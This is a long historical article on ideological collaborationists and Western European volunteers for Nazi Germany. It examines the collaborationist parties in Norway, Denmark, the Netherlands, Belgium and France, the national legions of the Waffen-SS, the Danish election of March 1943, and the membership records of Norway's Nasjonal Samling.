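# Ideological collaborationists and Western European volunteers for Nazi Germany: how many there were, who they were and why they joined

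## Who were the ideological collaborationists?

Ideological collaborationists were people in German-occupied Europe during the Second World War who helped Germany because they shared its cause. In Western Europe they joined parties that wanted Germany to win, wrote and broadcast its propaganda, and helped its police against resisters and Jews. A smaller number fought in German uniform. They were active in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, which Germany overran between April and June 1940. They were a small minority in each country.

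Far more people dealt with the Germans for reasons other than ideology. Civil servants kept ministries open, policemen kept order and factories filled German contracts. In *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, Lemmes (2008) points out that no occupation works without cooperation. He reserves the word "collaboration" for cooperation that was to some extent chosen and went beyond what people needed to live alongside the occupier.

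Historians commonly distinguish state collaboration from collaborationism, as the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann did in the *Journal of Modern History* in 1968. As the online encyclopedia EHNE summarises the distinction, state collaboration is what a government does to maintain public order and economic life, an interest it shares with the occupier. Collaborationism is individual and intentional, and comes from conviction. The word is older than Hoffmann's article. According to Durand's *Collaborations politiques franco-allemandes pendant la deuxième guerre mondiale*, activists in Paris who found the French government too timid called themselves *collaborationnistes* to distinguish themselves from its mere collaborators.

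The standard example of each is French. Marshal Philippe Pétain, the head of the French state, met Hitler at Montoire on 24 October 1940 and told the country six days later that he was entering "the path of collaboration". His government had sought the meeting. It believed that Germany had already won, and it wanted milder armistice terms and recognition of its authority over the whole country and over the million and a half French prisoners in German hands. Marcel Déat, a former socialist who ran a party and a daily newspaper in Paris, by contrast wanted a complete military, economic and political alliance with Germany for the length of the war, and afterwards a fascist France inside a fascist Europe.

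The line between the two is less clear than these examples suggest. Pétain's government passed repressive laws on its own initiative from autumn 1940, and Durand judges that its antisemitism went further than that of some collaborationists. Pétain's chief minister, Pierre Laval, declared in June 1942 that he wished for a German victory because otherwise Bolshevism would take hold everywhere. The Paris activists claimed to be loyal to Pétain, and many had career ambitions. Lemmes follows the historian Philippe Burrin in treating the difference as one of degree.

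That objection is stronger for individual motives than for programmes, since Déat's party existed to bring about a German victory and the French civil service did not. But nobody recorded people's convictions, so a count of collaborationists is in practice a count of people who joined an organisation, and joining is an imperfect sign of belief. In the autumn of 1941 the German military administration in France estimated that only 30 to 40 per cent of the French volunteers for the Eastern Front were "idealists". Joining later was no surer sign of conviction. Lemmes writes that from 1943 one could hardly remain a collaborationist without being a fascist, but he also finds that some who joined that year wanted a job or an escape from compulsory labour in Germany.

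### Five occupations and their parties

Hitler preferred to govern occupied countries through their established elites, who could get the population to obey, and he turned to local fascists mainly where those elites had left or would not serve. Collaborationists' access to government office therefore depended a good deal on the form of the occupation.

In **Norway** the king and the government refused to surrender and went into exile. Hitler put the country under a civilian Reich commissioner, Josef Terboven, who answered directly to Hitler. Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister, had led the fascist party Nasjonal Samling ("National Gathering", or NS) since 1933. On the day of the invasion, 9 April 1940, he proclaimed himself prime minister on the radio, but the Germans dropped him within a week. Terboven later gave most ministries to NS men, but Quisling became minister president only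 in February 1942, and still under Terboven. His appointment nevertheless raised hopes among collaborationists in other occupied countries, according to EHNE.

The **Netherlands** also had a Reich commissioner, the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who supervised the Dutch civil service after the queen and her ministers had left for London. The main collaborationist party was the National Socialist Movement (NSB), led by Anton Mussert, a civil engineer. The Germans never gave Mussert a government of his own, but NSB members obtained posts in local and national administration.

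In **Belgium** the government went into exile while the king stayed as a prisoner. A German military administration under General Alexander von Falkenhausen ran the country and two departments of northern France until the summer of 1944. Belgian collaborationism divided along the language border. In Dutch-speaking Flanders the main party was the Flemish National League (VNV), which Staf De Clercq led until his death in 1942 and Hendrik Elias led after him. Its rival DeVlag, led by Jef van de Wiele, had SS backing and wanted Flanders absorbed into the Reich. In French-speaking Belgium the movement was Rex, which was effectively under the personal control of its founder, the Catholic journalist Léon Degrelle.

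**Denmark** kept its king, its parliament and its elected government. Danish ministers negotiated with Germany through diplomatic channels and made large concessions, including joining the Anti-Comintern Pact, Germany's alliance against international communism. This was state collaboration in Hoffmann's sense, and it left the Danish Nazi party, the DNSAP, out of government. Frits Clausen, a doctor from southern Jutland, led the party from 1933 until 1944. The government ceased to function on 29 August 1943, after refusing a German ultimatum. Senior civil servants carried on the administration. Mogensen, in an essay on the rescue of the Danish Jews, describes how the German plenipotentiary, Werner Best, still hoped that autumn to resume the policy of negotiation with them.

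**France** had almost every form of German rule at once. Germany annexed Alsace and the Moselle in practice, attached the far north to the administration in Brussels, and placed the rest of the north and west, including Paris, under a military commander. Two-fifths of the country remained unoccupied until November 1942. Pétain's government was based in this zone, at Vichy, and allowed no political parties there, so the collaborationists gathered in Paris. After Pétain dismissed Laval in December 1940, the German ambassador, Otto Abetz, began to authorise and fund parties in Paris, partly to put pressure on Vichy and partly to keep the French divided. The largest were the French Popular Party (PPF) of Jacques Doriot, a former communist, and Déat's National Popular Rally (RNP). Marcel Bucard's Francist movement and Eugène Deloncle's Revolutionary Social Movement were smaller rivals from the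 far right.

The French Milice does not fit either of Hoffmann's categories. Laval founded it for the Vichy state in January 1943 as a paramilitary force to hunt resisters, and it also hunted Jews. But its commander, Joseph Darnand, joined the Waffen-SS that same year, and in January 1944 he entered the government with authority over the whole French police.

### The legions and the Waffen-SS

Western Europeans who wanted to fight for Germany could end up in either the regular German army or the Waffen-SS. The Waffen-SS was the armed branch of the SS, the Nazi party's security organisation under Heinrich Himmler, which saw itself as a racial elite.

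The SS was the first to recruit abroad, partly because the regular armed forces had a near-monopoly on German recruits. On 23 April 1940, two weeks after the invasion of Denmark and Norway, Himmler ordered the creation of a regiment called Nordland for volunteers from those countries. The Nazis regarded Danes, Norwegians, Dutch and Flemings as racially Germanic, like themselves. Bundgård Christensen, Poulsen and Scharff Smith (2023), in *Germanic and Western European Volunteers in the Waffen-SS*, argue that the SS wanted these "Germanic volunteers" above all as a foothold for joining their countries to a Greater Germany. They cite Hanns Albin Rauter, the senior SS and police leader in the Netherlands, who told Himmler in September 1941 that with 5,000 Dutch SS men on his side he would not worry about the country's future. In Norway too, the SS expected returning soldiers to take key posts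 in the administration and the police, according to *On Norwegian Soil*.

Few men volunteered at first. Germany's non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union made it hard to appeal to anticommunists, and Danes and Norwegians who enlisted were joining the force that had just occupied their countries. The invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 removed the obstacle to recruiting anticommunists and made the occupation less of a deterrent. German propaganda now presented the war as a European crusade against Bolshevism. Estes (2003), in *A European Anabasis*, a study of the western volunteers, calls the Russo-German war the catalyst for the fortunes of foreigners in the German forces.

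The new instrument was the national legion, a unit for men of one country. Legions accepted recruits who were not Nazis or who fell short of the physical standards of the SS. Race decided which force a legion belonged to:

| Recruits | Legion of 1941 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegians | Norwegian Legion | Waffen-SS |
| Danes | Frikorps Danmark | Waffen-SS |
| Dutch | Netherlands Legion | Waffen-SS |
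| Flemings | Flemish Legion | Waffen-SS |
| French-speaking Belgians | Walloon Legion | German army |
| French | Legion of French Volunteers Against Bolshevism (LVF) | German army |

Osprey Publishing's *Belgian Waffen-SS Legions & Brigades, 1941–1944* describes how this division applied to Belgians, two groups of whom fought the same enemy in different armies.

Local Nazi parties helped raise the legions. *The Danish Volunteers in the Waffen SS*, by Bundgård Christensen, Poulsen and Scharff Smith, explains that the parties hoped to look like patriotic anticommunists rather than German hirelings, and to use the veterans later as the core of national Nazi armies able to seize power at home. This attempt to appeal beyond Nazi circles had limited success in Denmark, where recruitment rose but recruits still came mainly from those circles. The SS and the parties wanted different things from the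 volunteers. *Legion Norge*, by the same historians, finds that conflict with the Germans marked the Norwegian, Flemish and Dutch legions, while conflict in the Danish legion was more between Nazis and non-Nazis.

The split between the two forces did not last. In 1943 the SS disbanded its legions and moved the men into larger formations, including the new Nordland division. That year it also took over the Walloon unit and began accepting Frenchmen. In late 1944 it combined French SS men, members of the Milice and other collaborationists in a formation called Charlemagne.

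From June 1941, Germany also demanded more food, weapons and labour from the occupied countries, and resistance movements grew. According to EHNE, the elites who had cooperated until then gradually withdrew or became less useful, and collaborationists took some of their places. The public was turning against the collaborationists at the same time.

### What the evidence can count

Election results are the only measure of support across a whole population, and almost all of them date from before the war. Only Denmark held a national election under occupation, in March 1943. Votes for Rex or the NSB in the 1930s were cast in free countries at peace, so they are weak evidence of what those voters did after German troops arrived.

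Party registers are better sources for the war years. A surviving register can give each member's age, sex, occupation, home district and date of joining. That is enough to track the party's growth month by month and to test the claim that members came mainly from the poor, the failed and the isolated. The peak membership shown in a register is always lower than the total number of people who ever belonged, because some members left while others joined.

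Counts of volunteers from recruitment files depend on whether they include all applicants or only the men accepted. Around 12,000 Danes volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which admitted about 6,000. For the LVF, Lemmes gives 13,400 applicants and 5,800 men enrolled; the others failed on health or police records. The number of applicants is the better measure of how many men were willing to serve, while the number enrolled better measures how many Germany gained. Adding unit totals together can also count the same man twice. For example, many former LVF members joined a German air force transport corps that recruited in France from July 1942.

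Trial files contain much biographical detail, but they cover only people whose conduct was punishable under their country's law. Norway made membership of NS during the occupation an offence, so its investigators dealt with ordinary members as well as leaders. The Danish law of 1 June 1945 punished armed service for Germany but not the government's official cooperation, so Danish courts applied something close to Hoffmann's distinction two decades before he published it. They sentenced about 3,300 former soldiers, but about 2,000 of the Danes in the Waffen-SS had died in the war and were never tried. Defendants also had good reason to plead youth, poverty or ignorance rather than admit ideological conviction.

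Diaries and letters from the time are the best source for what volunteers believed, but they are poor evidence of how many believed it, because nobody knows how typical the surviving ones are. The Danish research team mentioned above used archives in Germany, Russia, the Czech Republic and Denmark, borrowed material from private collectors and interviewed former soldiers. Veterans' later recollections need more caution. Estes describes an apologist literature, beginning with the former SS general Felix Steiner, that inflated the number of volunteers and presented the Waffen-SS as a forerunner of NATO. He also notes that veterans claimed only afterwards to have done it all for Europe.

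Sympathisers who never joined anything are the hardest to count. Burrin estimated from the sales of collaborationist weeklies that France had one or two million of them. Under 1 per cent of the French population joined a collaborationist party, according to Durand. Buying a paper took little commitment, and German money helped to print it in large quantities, so Burrin's estimate is best read as an upper limit on sympathy.

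## How many people voted for these parties?

Voting takes little effort, and a secret ballot keeps the voter's choice from the neighbours. Election results can therefore show sympathy among people who would not have joined a party. Before the war, they show very little sympathy in Norway and Denmark, and somewhat more in the Netherlands.

| Party | Country | Election | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
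| NS | Norway | 1933 | 2.2% |
| NS | Norway | 1936 | 1.8% |
| DNSAP | Denmark | 1935 | 1.0% |
| DNSAP | Denmark | 1939 | 1.8% |
| NSB | Netherlands | Before the war | Close to 4% |

Nasjonal Samling won 27,850 votes in 1933 and about 1,300 fewer in 1936. It never won a seat in Norway's 150-member parliament. *Folketingsvalgene 1913-1953*, the Danish parliament's table of results, gives the Danish Nazi party (DNSAP) 757 votes in 1932, 16,257 in 1935 and 31,032 in 1939, when it won its first three seats. Its share of the vote was similar to the share that had won Nasjonal Samling no seats, but Denmark, unlike Norway, reserved 31 seats for bringing each party's representation into line with its national vote. All three DNSAP members got their seats through this rule.

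The Dutch figure comes from *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*, a summary by NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation. Two of the larger movements, the NSB and Rex, were already past their electoral peak when Germany invaded. The NSB had done better in the provincial elections of 1935. Rex peaked in the Belgian parliamentary election of 1936 and lost much of its vote by 1939, after the other parties and the Catholic hierarchy had united against Degrelle. The VNV kept its voters. Both Belgian parties won larger shares than the Danish or Norwegian Nazis ever did, and a national percentage understates the VNV's support because the party competed almost entirely for Dutch-speaking votes.

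No comparable figure exists for the French parties because neither ever ran in a general election. France held its last general election before the war in the spring of 1936. Doriot founded the PPF that summer, and Déat founded the RNP under German occupation in 1941.

### The Danish election of March 1943

The terms of the Danish members of parliament elected in 1939 were due to expire on 2 April 1943. The government needed German consent to hold an election, and it was far from certain to get it. The German authorities had refused to allow municipal elections in 1941 because they feared unrest (Pedersen 1977, *Socialdemokratiet og kommunalvalget den 5. maj 1943*). According to a January 1943 report from Stockholm, printed in New Zealand's Grey River Argus as *Danish Elections* (1943), the German plenipotentiary, Werner Best, had forbidden the parliamentary election on the ground that Germany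 could not tolerate a free vote in an occupied country.

The report was wrong, or Best changed his mind. Germany gave final approval on 1 March, three weeks before polling day. It had always maintained that Denmark was still an independent state, and an election supported that claim. The election also suited Best's method of governing. He wanted to supervise a working Danish administration because this required the fewest German troops and officials. He had already pushed Clausen's Nazis aside in favour of the established politicians, so a victory for those politicians did not threaten his policy.

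Eight parties and one independent candidate took part. The Communists could not take part. According to Danmarks Statistik's official report on the election, *Rigsdagsvalgene i marts og april 1943* (1943), a Danish law of 22 August 1941 had dissolved their party, which had won 2.4 per cent of the vote and three seats in 1939. The Slesvig Party, which represented the German minority near the southern border, was free to stand but did not. The DNSAP put up 116 candidates, against 87 in 1939, and left only three of the country's 117 nomination districts without one.

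The parties that cooperated with Germany campaigned for national unity and a high turnout. Pedersen sees some fear behind this, since their leaders now had to face voters. Opponents of cooperation gave conflicting advice. The underground Communists asked people to cast blank ballots, while John Christmas Møller, a Conservative politician who had gone to London, told listeners to vote for one of "the six decent parties", which included Dansk Samling ("Danish Unity"), a small nationalist party that opposed cooperation.

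On 23 March, 89.5 per cent of the electorate voted, up from 79.2 per cent in 1939 and more than in any earlier Danish election.

| Party | Share, 1939 | Share, 1943 | Seats, 1939 | Seats, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 42.9% | 44.5% | 64 | 66 |
| Conservatives | 17.8% | 21.0% | 26 | 31 |
| Venstre (Liberals) | 18.2% | 18.7% | 30 | 28 |
| Social Liberals | 9.5% | 8.7% | 14 | 13 |
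| Dansk Samling | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0 | 3 |
| DNSAP | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3 | 3 |
| Communists | 2.4% | Banned | 3 | Banned |

The DNSAP won 43,309 votes and kept its three seats in a chamber of 149. The result was humiliating because the party had talked confidently of winning 20 seats, according to *Who were the Danish Nazis?*, Djursaa's (1980) report on her study of the party's membership. Under Denmark's proportional system, 20 seats would have taken roughly 270,000 votes, more than six times what the party received. It had also had three years of German money and influence, though Djursaa adds that the Germans never backed it wholeheartedly.

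Djursaa puts the DNSAP's vote at about 45,000 in both 1939 and 1943, which is slightly high for 1943 and much too high for 1939. Danmarks Statistik's *Rigsdagsvalgene og folkeafstemningen i april og maj 1939* (1939) records 31,032 votes, the same number as the parliament's table. The 1939 total comes near 45,000 only if one adds the 15,016 votes of the Slesvig Party, whose voters Djursaa treats as a separate problem. Her figures therefore miss a rise of about 40 per cent in the DNSAP's vote under the occupation. The party's share of valid votes rose much less, because the total number of valid votes also rose, by 18 per cent. Its share of everyone entitled to vote rose from 1.4 to 1.9 per cent.

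The growth was also uneven. In Copenhagen and its suburbs the DNSAP's vote more than doubled, from 8,165 to 17,264, which accounts for about three-quarters of the national increase. In rural districts it fell from about 13,400 to about 12,400, even though more people voted. The party had begun in the southern borderland, where it still had its strongholds and had at times won more than a quarter of the vote in individual places. During the occupation, a much larger share of its support came from the capital.

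Judging by the official figures, most supporters of the missing Slesvig Party appear to have stayed at home rather than switched to the DNSAP, the other Nazi party, so they probably explain little of the increase. Turnout in the southern Jutland districts fell from 92.4 to 79.5 per cent while it rose everywhere else, and Danmarks Statistik attributes the fall to the Slesvig Party's absence. Dall, in *Nationalkamp i nazismens skygge*, describes the DNSAP and the minority's own Nazi party as rivals with conflicting national aims. Clausen was a Danish patriot from a region that had been German until 1920.

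### What the Danish vote measured

There is little reason to think that fear distorted the count. Danish parliamentary elections had been secret since 1901, and in 1943 voters still marked a cross on a printed ballot that listed the candidates. Election boards rejected any ballot with an identifying mark, which made it harder for voters to prove how they had voted. They threw out about 3,600 ballots for such marks or for multiple crosses, almost the same number as in 1939. A Dane who wanted Germany to win could vote for the DNSAP in secret, so social pressure cannot explain the party's low vote in the way that it could explain a low membership.

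Although the ballot was secret, the campaign was not free. One party was illegal and the country was occupied, so voters could not hear an open argument against cooperation. These restrictions hurt Germany's opponents, so they are very unlikely to have reduced the DNSAP's vote.

A more serious limitation is that only people aged 25 or over could vote, which left about 2.28 million voters in a population of 3.94 million. The results therefore exclude the views of men in their late teens and early twenties. The Danish election also came seven weeks after the German surrender at Stalingrad, and the DNSAP might have done better in 1941, when Germany still seemed to be winning.

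It is much harder to tell whether Danes were voting for resistance or for cooperation. *Danes Pass Judgment*, a comment in the Allied press three days after the election, called the result "an uncompromising rebuff for Berlin". It was certainly a rebuff to the Danish Nazis, but almost 93 per cent of valid votes went to the four large parties that cooperated with Germany. The government they supported condemned sabotage and appealed to the public not to support it, according to Aarhus University's history of the period. One could read the election as an endorsement of that policy.

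The problem with this reading is that people could vote for the old parties for opposite reasons. Voters who approved of cooperation would choose one of them, but so might voters who hated it and wanted to show support for parliamentary democracy, as Christmas Møller had advised from London. The high turnout is consistent with both motives.

The blank ballots provide one test, since a voter who cast one rejected every party. Election boards counted about 23,700, up from just over 4,000 in 1939. (Pedersen's figure of 29,800 is the total for all rejected papers.) More than half of the rejected papers came from the capital, where the Communists had also been strongest. The increase in blank ballots was still less than half the 40,893 votes the Communists had won in 1939, so most of their former supporters must have ignored the party's advice. Pedersen calls the campaign a fiasco and blames divisions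 among the underground groups and a wave of national enthusiasm in the days before the vote.

He nevertheless finds signs of a mood against cooperation in how votes shifted between the legal parties. Dansk Samling rose from 8,553 votes to 43,367, which put it 58 votes ahead of the DNSAP. The Conservatives, who took part in cooperation but campaigned against the government, gained five seats. The Social Democrats, the leading party of government, gained votes nationally but lost ground in the cities. Their share of the vote fell in all 15 Copenhagen districts, and from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent across them overall.

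Dansk Samling's gain is the clearest part of this evidence, because its opposition to cooperation set the party apart. The Social Democratic losses are weaker evidence, since Pedersen attributes them largely to worsening economic and social conditions. Municipal elections on 5 May support that explanation. In many towns, local branches of the labourers' union, whose members were the lowest-paid workers, put up their own lists against the Social Democrats, who lost 37 council seats in the towns. Pedersen also warns that small net changes between Danish parties can conceal very large movements of voters in both directions. Because of such hidden movements, and because nobody interviewed the voters of 1943 at the time, it is impossible to say how many Danes supported cooperation. The Communists' 12.5 per cent in October 1945 does not help much, since by then Denmark had been liberated and voters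 knew who had resisted.

The vote is a better measure of support for the DNSAP, but the party's 2 per cent may well understate the share of Danes who held fascist opinions. Djursaa thinks the party's basic problem was that it preached nationalism while copying the country that most threatened Denmark. Its first programme was almost a direct translation of Hitler's. After April 1940, she writes, Danes universally saw its members as Germany's lackeys. A nationalist who despised parliament and feared communism therefore had a good reason to vote for someone else.

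This objection matters less for a count of collaborationists, because voting for a party widely seen as serving Germany was a fair sign of willingness to help Germany. The party's reputation may have driven away some patriots, as Djursaa's argument implies, but its vote still rose above its pre-war level. Djursaa counts 24 Danish Nazi parties formed between 1930 and 1945, most of them tiny, and uses the DNSAP's vote as a guide to support for all of them. She considers the resulting figure of 2 per cent of the electorate rather generous.

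The ratio of votes to members suggests that the DNSAP did not have many silent sympathisers outside its membership. Djursaa estimates from a sample of membership forms that the party had about 5,000 members at the end of 1939 and 21,500 at its peak in March 1943. That is about six voters for every member around the time of the first election and only two at the second. The comparison is rough because some members were too young to vote. But membership quadrupled while the vote grew by 40 per cent, which means that the party was far better at recruiting people already inclined to support it than at persuading others.

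## Who joined Nasjonal Samling in Norway, and when?

Nasjonal Samling (NS) had over 43,000 adult members in late 1943, many more than the votes it had won in any election. Relative to population, it was nearly three times the size of the Danish Nazi party (DNSAP), although the two had won similar shares of the vote before the war. The DNSAP had been the larger of the two in 1939, so the whole difference arose under the occupation. After the invasion, NS became Norway's only legal party and a route to public office, neither of which was true of the DNSAP in Denmark.

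### How the party grew

NS had about 8,000 members in 1936. Electoral defeat set its factions against each other and many members resigned, leaving about 2,500 in 1939. According to DigitaltMuseum, an online catalogue of Norwegian museum collections, the party probably had only a few hundred members just before the German invasion in April 1940. Other estimates are closer to 2,000.

Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954), the official statistical report on Norway's post-war treason cases, gives the party's own counts from October 1940 onward. The monthly averages below are calculated from those counts.

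| Date | Members, without the youth wing | Average net change per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1940 | 6,943 | |
| January 1941 | 23,797 | +5,600 |
| January 1942 | 34,434 | +890 |
| January 1943 | 41,183 | +560 |
| January 1944 | 43,289 | +180 |
| October 1944 | 42,444 | −90 |

Membership more than tripled in the last months of 1940. On 25 September Terboven had banned every other party and given NS a majority in a new governing council. Over the next three months the new rulers reorganised county and municipal government, so party membership could now help a career. According to DigitaltMuseum, some of the new support came from people who expected Germany to win. That was reasonable in the autumn after the fall of France.

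Membership kept growing in 1941, but much more slowly. Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June, but annual counts cannot show whether anticommunists joined in response.

Early in 1942 belonging to the party became both more attractive and more dangerous. On 22 January the government in exile issued its first treason ordinance, which made membership punishable. On 1 February Quisling became minister president. His government then tried to force teachers into an association under NS control and children into the party's youth service. Most teachers refused, and the authorities sent hundreds of them to forced labour in the far north. The bishops and most of the clergy gave up their state offices in protest. The party still grew by about 6,700 members over the year. These conflicts may well have slowed its growth, but the net figure doesn't show how many people resigned while others joined.

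By 1943, when Germany was plainly losing ground, recruitment had nearly stopped. Membership, including the youth wing, peaked at 49,650 on 1 September that year. Halvorsen, a Norwegian official, said in *Behandlingen av de norske landssvikfanger*, a 1946 lecture to a Danish course for prison staff, that about 6,300 of these members belonged to the youth wing. That leaves about 43,400 adults, the same figure DigitaltMuseum gives for November.

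Membership then fell surprisingly little. On 1 January 1945 the party still had 46,904 members, youth included, only 5.5 per cent below the peak. Members may have stayed out of loyalty, or because resigning so late did little to protect them from punishment. After the war Norwegian courts punished hardly anyone who had left before the ordinance of January 1942, but a member who left in 1944 was still liable. It is hard to know how many members understood this at the time.

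Statistisk Sentralbyrå cites an estimate, based on the party's card index, that just over 60,000 people belonged to NS at some point during the occupation. More than 10,000 of them had therefore already left or not yet joined when membership peaked.

### Founders and later joiners

Prewar NS members were a small part of the wartime party. Even if all 2,500 members of 1939 stayed on, they made up less than 6 per cent of the adult membership in late 1943. They had joined or stayed in a party with no seats in parliament and no obvious future, so probably few did so to advance their careers. Belief and personal advantage are much harder to separate as motives among those who joined from the autumn of 1940 onwards.

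The party's founders came from a narrow and fairly privileged circle. According to Bjørgum (1983), in *Arbeidsløshet og fascisme*, Quisling and a small group around him founded a forerunner, Nordisk Folkereisning ("Nordic Popular Rising"), in March 1931. They then presented it to a larger meeting of fairly prominent men, mainly army officers and businessmen. Quisling had by then gained access to business circles led by Johan Throne-Holst, director of the chocolate manufacturer Freia and president of the Federation of Norwegian Industries.

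Quisling wanted a different following, and argued in newspaper articles in 1930 that a new national party had to win over the workers above all. He proposed higher real wages, a planned role for the state in the economy and a new chamber of trade unions and business organisations. Bjørgum uses these articles to question the claim that Norwegian fascists, unlike those elsewhere, never tried to appeal to the working class.

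The attempt failed in the 1930s. About 12 per cent of voters left their old party at the 1933 election, when unemployment was high, but many of them went to Labour, which had adopted a crisis programme centred on creating work. Labour's share of the vote rose from 31.4 to almost 41 per cent. Bjørgum asks whether NS might have entered parliament if Labour had offered nothing new. Nobody can test that, though many commentators at the time had expected NS to win seats.

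By the end of the war the membership was much more mixed. Halvorsen gives the largest groups:

| Occupation | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Industry and crafts | 21.1% |
| Domestic work, including housewives | 19.7% |
| Farming and forestry | 17.3% |
| Commerce | 13.0% |
| Transport | 5.0% |
| Teaching and science | 4.9% |
| No occupation | 4.7% |
| Police | 3.9% |

The contrast with the officers and businessmen of 1931 is only weak evidence that the party's founders had higher status than the people who joined later. These categories are branches of the economy rather than social classes, so "industry and crafts" covers both factory owners and their employees. The people at a founders' meeting are also a poor guide to the 8,000 who were members in 1936.

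Policemen are the clearest case of over-representation. Norway had about 2.5 million inhabitants over the age of 14, so it would have needed nearly 100,000 policemen for them to make up 3.9 per cent of that population. But this does not show that policemen were unusually keen to join. Statistisk Sentralbyrå warns that the party's statistics record the job a member held in November 1944, and that very many members had probably changed jobs after joining. Some of the policemen may therefore have been NS members before they joined the police. The bureau concludes that these statistics cannot show which occupations the party recruited from.

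### Did joining spread by contact?

One way to explain when people joined is to treat membership as something that spread from existing members to others. The Norwegian political scientist Stein Ugelvik Larsen took this approach in *The spread of nazism as a diffusion process* (1980), which compares how membership spread in different occupations and regions between 1933 and 1945.

Hernes (1980), in *Predicting Support for the Women's Movement*, sets out the basic model for a quite different movement. Suppose that *N* people might eventually join and that *n* of them have already done so. Each member can meet each of the *N* − *n* people who have not joined, so the number of possible meetings is *n* × (*N* − *n*). If a fixed fraction *a* of those meetings produces a new member, then the number joining in a short period is:

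**Δn / Δt = a × n × (N − n)**

In a group of twenty people with five members, there are 75 possible meetings between a member and a non-member. With ten members there are 100, the maximum. Growth is slow at first, because few people can pass the idea on, and fastest when half the potential members have joined. It slows again as the party runs out of people to persuade. Plotted over time, total membership forms an S-shaped curve. The fraction *a* can differ between groups, so it makes sense to compare occupations and regions.

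Hernes contrasts this with a broadcast model, in which people respond separately to one central source such as the radio. The number joining at any time depends only on how many have not yet joined, so growth is fastest at the start and slows after that.

A rough calculation from the party's counts suggests that neither model is enough for the country as a whole. The calculation assumes that 44,000 adults were willing to join. If joining had kept spreading by contact as readily as it did between October 1940 and January 1941, NS would have had about 43,000 adult members by July 1941. It did not reach that number until two years later. The broadcast model also predicts too much growth, with about 42,000 members by January 1942, when the actual number was 34,434. The contact rate *a* has to fall by more than four-fifths after January 1941 to fit the counts.

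The most likely reason is that the political changes of autumn 1940 briefly made joining much more attractive. Contact may still have determined who responded. The models also assume a fixed pool of potential members, but the ban on other parties could have enlarged it. Hernes notes that diffusion models often assume people keep an idea once they accept it, whereas thousands of Norwegians left NS.

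Regional figures fit the idea better. They come from the party's records, which officials checked after the war and judged fairly reliable for this purpose. The table gives members, including the youth wing, as a percentage of the 1930 population.

| Region | January 1941 | January 1942 | January 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Oslo | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Hedmark (inland east) | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
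| Oppland (inland east) | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Nord-Trøndelag (centre) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Finnmark (far north) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Sogn og Fjordane (west coast) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Norway | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

The party started strongly in the capital and the inland east and had almost stopped growing there by January 1942. Hedmark and Oppland had already given it fairly strong support before the war, so new recruits there were more likely to know an existing member. Nord-Trøndelag and Finnmark began with few members and nearly caught up later. This pattern is roughly consistent with membership spreading outwards from older strongholds.

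But contact cannot explain why Sogn og Fjordane stayed at 0.4 per cent, or why Finnmark ended with more than twice the share of neighbouring Troms. Haakon Bingen, the official who compiled the figures, advised great caution in comparing districts. He thought the Oslo figure was probably too high because the party's head offices drew members to the capital. Some counties also had very few members. Finnmark had 1,221 in January 1945, so a few hundred people could change its position considerably.

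The trials provide some further support. Johannes Andenæs, a law professor who wrote about the motives of the accused, observed that joining often seemed to depend heavily on a person's social surroundings, and Statistisk Sentralbyrå reports that Bingen's research also suggested this. But people with similar surroundings may have joined for similar reasons without persuading one another.

### Women, young people and families

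Records from Norway's treason settlement are the best source for the sex of NS members. Investigators opened about 92,800 cases. Statistisk Sentralbyrå counted 46,085 people whom the authorities punished and another 5,299 whom they considered guilty but did not prosecute. The bureau estimates that just over 45,000 of these 51,384 people had belonged to NS, about three-quarters of everyone who was a member at any time during the occupation.

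The missing quarter differed from the members who were tried, because prosecutors generally spared passive members who had left before Quisling's appointment in February 1942. The trial records therefore cover people who stayed better than those who joined and then left. The bureau's form also left out occupation, education and family background, because the courts were too busy to collect them, and dates of joining were often incomplete. For joining dates and occupations, historians therefore depend on the party's own files, such as the membership records that Riksarkivet, the Norwegian national archives, holds by county and local branch.

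About 16,000 of the members in the trial statistics, somewhat more than a third, were women. Party membership was the only offence for 72 per cent of the women punished, compared with 34 per cent of the men. Women made up only 1.8 per cent of those convicted under the penal code's treason clauses, which the courts used for the most serious cases.

Some of the legal categories are misleading. Over half of the women punished for "economic treason", an offence meant for war profiteers, were under 25. The bureau found that many of them were girls who had taken jobs with the Germans and whose cases had been recorded under the wrong section of the law.

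The age figures need similar care. Only 7 per cent of those punished were under 21, as were 2.7 per cent of the men punished for membership alone, partly because prosecutors dropped most cases against youth members who had left by their eighteenth birthday or were still under 18 at the liberation. The bureau also had to abandon a detailed breakdown by age after a check of about 300 files found serious errors in its dates. Even so, NS was mainly a party of adults, since the youth wing provided only about one in eight members at the peak.

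Among those punished, 7.9 per cent of men and 1.3 per cent of women had a criminal record, compared with 44.7 per cent of men and 30.2 per cent of women punished for ordinary crimes in the same years. This does not show whether the first group was more or less law-abiding than other Norwegians. The bureau suspects that it missed some earlier convictions, especially among people punished only for membership.

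*Myndighetene og NS-barnene i Norge etter 1945* (Vaale, 2023), a government-commissioned study of how schools, courts and welfare offices treated the children of party members after the war, puts the number of "NS children" at about 100,000. Almost all of the children Vaale studied had one or two parents in the party, which he could confirm from a digitised card index of every member. He also counts a few minors who had joined without their parents. He does not say how many members were parents, but 100,000 children is a large number beside 60,000 members, which is hard to reconcile with a party made up mostly of people without family ties.

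### Passive members and the sworn core

Norwegian authorities punished 21,897 people only for being members of Nasjonal Samling, nearly half of everyone they punished. They waived prosecution of another 4,757 for the same offence. Together, these two groups made up about 59 per cent of the members in the trial statistics.

Many of the remaining members had clearly done more than join. Statistisk Sentralbyrå notes that the offence covered everyone from members on paper to people who had worked actively for the party. Of the 40,129 members liable under the special treason law, about a quarter were also liable for active treason, which included informing and some military service for Germany. About 5,000 other people, most of them probably members, faced the more serious charges under the penal code.

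Nasjonal Samling's militia, the Hird, had about 20,000 members, but only some 8,000 were active, according to *On Norwegian Soil*. The Hird included youth branches, so these figures can't be treated as a subset of the party's adult membership.

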